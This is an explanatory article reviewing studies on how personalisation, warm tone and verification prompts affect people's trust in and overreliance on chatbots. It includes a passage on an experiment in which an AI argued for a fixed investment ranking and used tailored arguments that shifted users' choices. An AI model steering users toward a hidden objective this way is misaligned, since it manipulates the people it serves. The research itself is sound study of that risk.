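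Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just checked an answer and found it wrong. The researchers meant to measure people's general attitude to chatbots, but recent experience can easily affect it.

Checking also did not clearly improve accuracy. People who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who opened more AI sources were somewhat more accurate overall. The researchers had chosen questions on which websites conflict or mislead. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which is part of France. Looking up a rent figure in the charity's own records should work better than searching the web for the answer to a trick question.

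The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were also about twice as high when the chatbot's tone was warm as when it was neutral, although warmth did not reliably reduce accuracy on those questions or change how often people checked. Personalised chatbots may have the same effect, because people tend to see them as warm.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions whether trust and checking have to be opposites. Much of the research on reliance studies users who accept or override a single recommendation. Chatbot users, by contrast, rephrase questions, refine answers and combine parts of several replies, and checking can become a routine part of that work. The analyst might trust her chatbot and still look up every figure.

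Yazan and colleagues found strong habits, which fits this view, even though trust predicted checking in their experiment. If checking is largely a habit, an organisation may achieve more by making it a routine step before a report goes out than by trying to make staff more suspicious of AI.

### Prompts to verify

Designers can also build checking into the chatbot. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment in which 477 people used an AI that gave them misinformation. Some saw no verification feature, some saw only a cue that one existed, some could choose to use it, and some had to use it. Liao and Sundar also made the AI more conversational for some people than for others.

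People trusted the more conversational AI more. Using the verification feature made people find the misinformation less credible and made them less likely to assume that information from a machine must be good. This fits Sundar's distinction between noticing a feature and using it, since the benefit came from using it.

A full assessment would also need to include accurate answers. If a verification step makes people doubt true answers as much as false ones, it replaces overreliance with underreliance. Suppose that with the step, the analyst accepts 8 of 20 wrong figures instead of 16, but also accepts only 60 of 80 correct figures instead of 76. She avoids 8 errors but rejects 16 more correct figures, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong figure does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

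Telling people that an answer is personalised probably isn't enough to protect them. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed the tailoring and felt its influence, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking. The researchers suggest that designers also disclose the AI's objective and let users control how it uses their personal information. An investor told that the AI had to argue for a fixed ranking would have a much better reason to discount its advice than one told only that it had used her age.

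### Help that adjusts to the user's trust

Personalisation can also reduce overreliance if the system adapts to how much someone trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with doctors making diagnoses and other people answering science questions. Each person solved 30 problems and learned the correct answer after each one. When their trust rating rose above 8 out of 10, the AI gave reasons why its next recommendation might be wrong.

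These *counter-explanations* reduced overreliance at moments of high trust by 10% to 23%, compared with the same AI without them. Overreliance was measured only on problems where the person had first disagreed with the AI's wrong answer. Showing counter-explanations every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A compulsory ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, without giving people any new information.

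The researchers treated low trust in a similar way, since they aimed to improve calibration and not simply to lower trust. When trust fell below 5, the AI explained why its recommendation might be right, and people rejected fewer correct answers. Showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

Most of these experiments used a simulated assistant, but the approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1.

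| Moments of very low or high trust | Ordinary assistant | Trust-adjusted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct decisions at either extreme | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the study measured whether people accepted right and wrong answers. The groups were small, though, with only 30 people in each for the test that used the real model. When their trust was high, people still accepted more than two-fifths of the wrong answers.

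The system also depended on information that chatbots rarely have. People rated their trust after every problem and learned whether the AI had been right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interaction alone, the estimates from their best method correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.51), and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust. A chatbot that misjudged a user's trust might cast doubt on its advice when the user was already too sceptical.

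For the analyst, a simpler version could respond to the task instead of her state of mind. Before she exports a report, the chatbot could list any figures with no source attached and make her open a source for each one or mark it as unchecked. Whether a figure has a source is easier to establish than how much she trusts the system.

### Which links have evidence

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
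| Tailored answers seem personal | Shown in two experiments, although people can miss subtle tailoring |
| Seeming personal raises trust | A survey found a correlation, but tailoring did not detectably raise trust in either experiment |
| Trust reduces checking | A correlation with tracked behaviour, but the researchers measured trust afterwards |
| Less checking leads to more errors | Not shown for ordinary websites, on questions chosen because sources mislead |
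| Higher trust goes with accepting more wrong answers | Found in both the web-tracking experiment and the trust-adjustment study, but neither assigned people's trust |

No experiment described here has shown that personalising an answer makes people more likely to accept an error. Personalisation had its clearest effect in the investment experiment, where tailored arguments changed people's rankings. This effect did not come from greater trust, since people's opinion of the AI stayed much the same. To test whether it leads to overreliance, researchers could repeat the experiment with the AI recommending an option that is clearly worse than the others.
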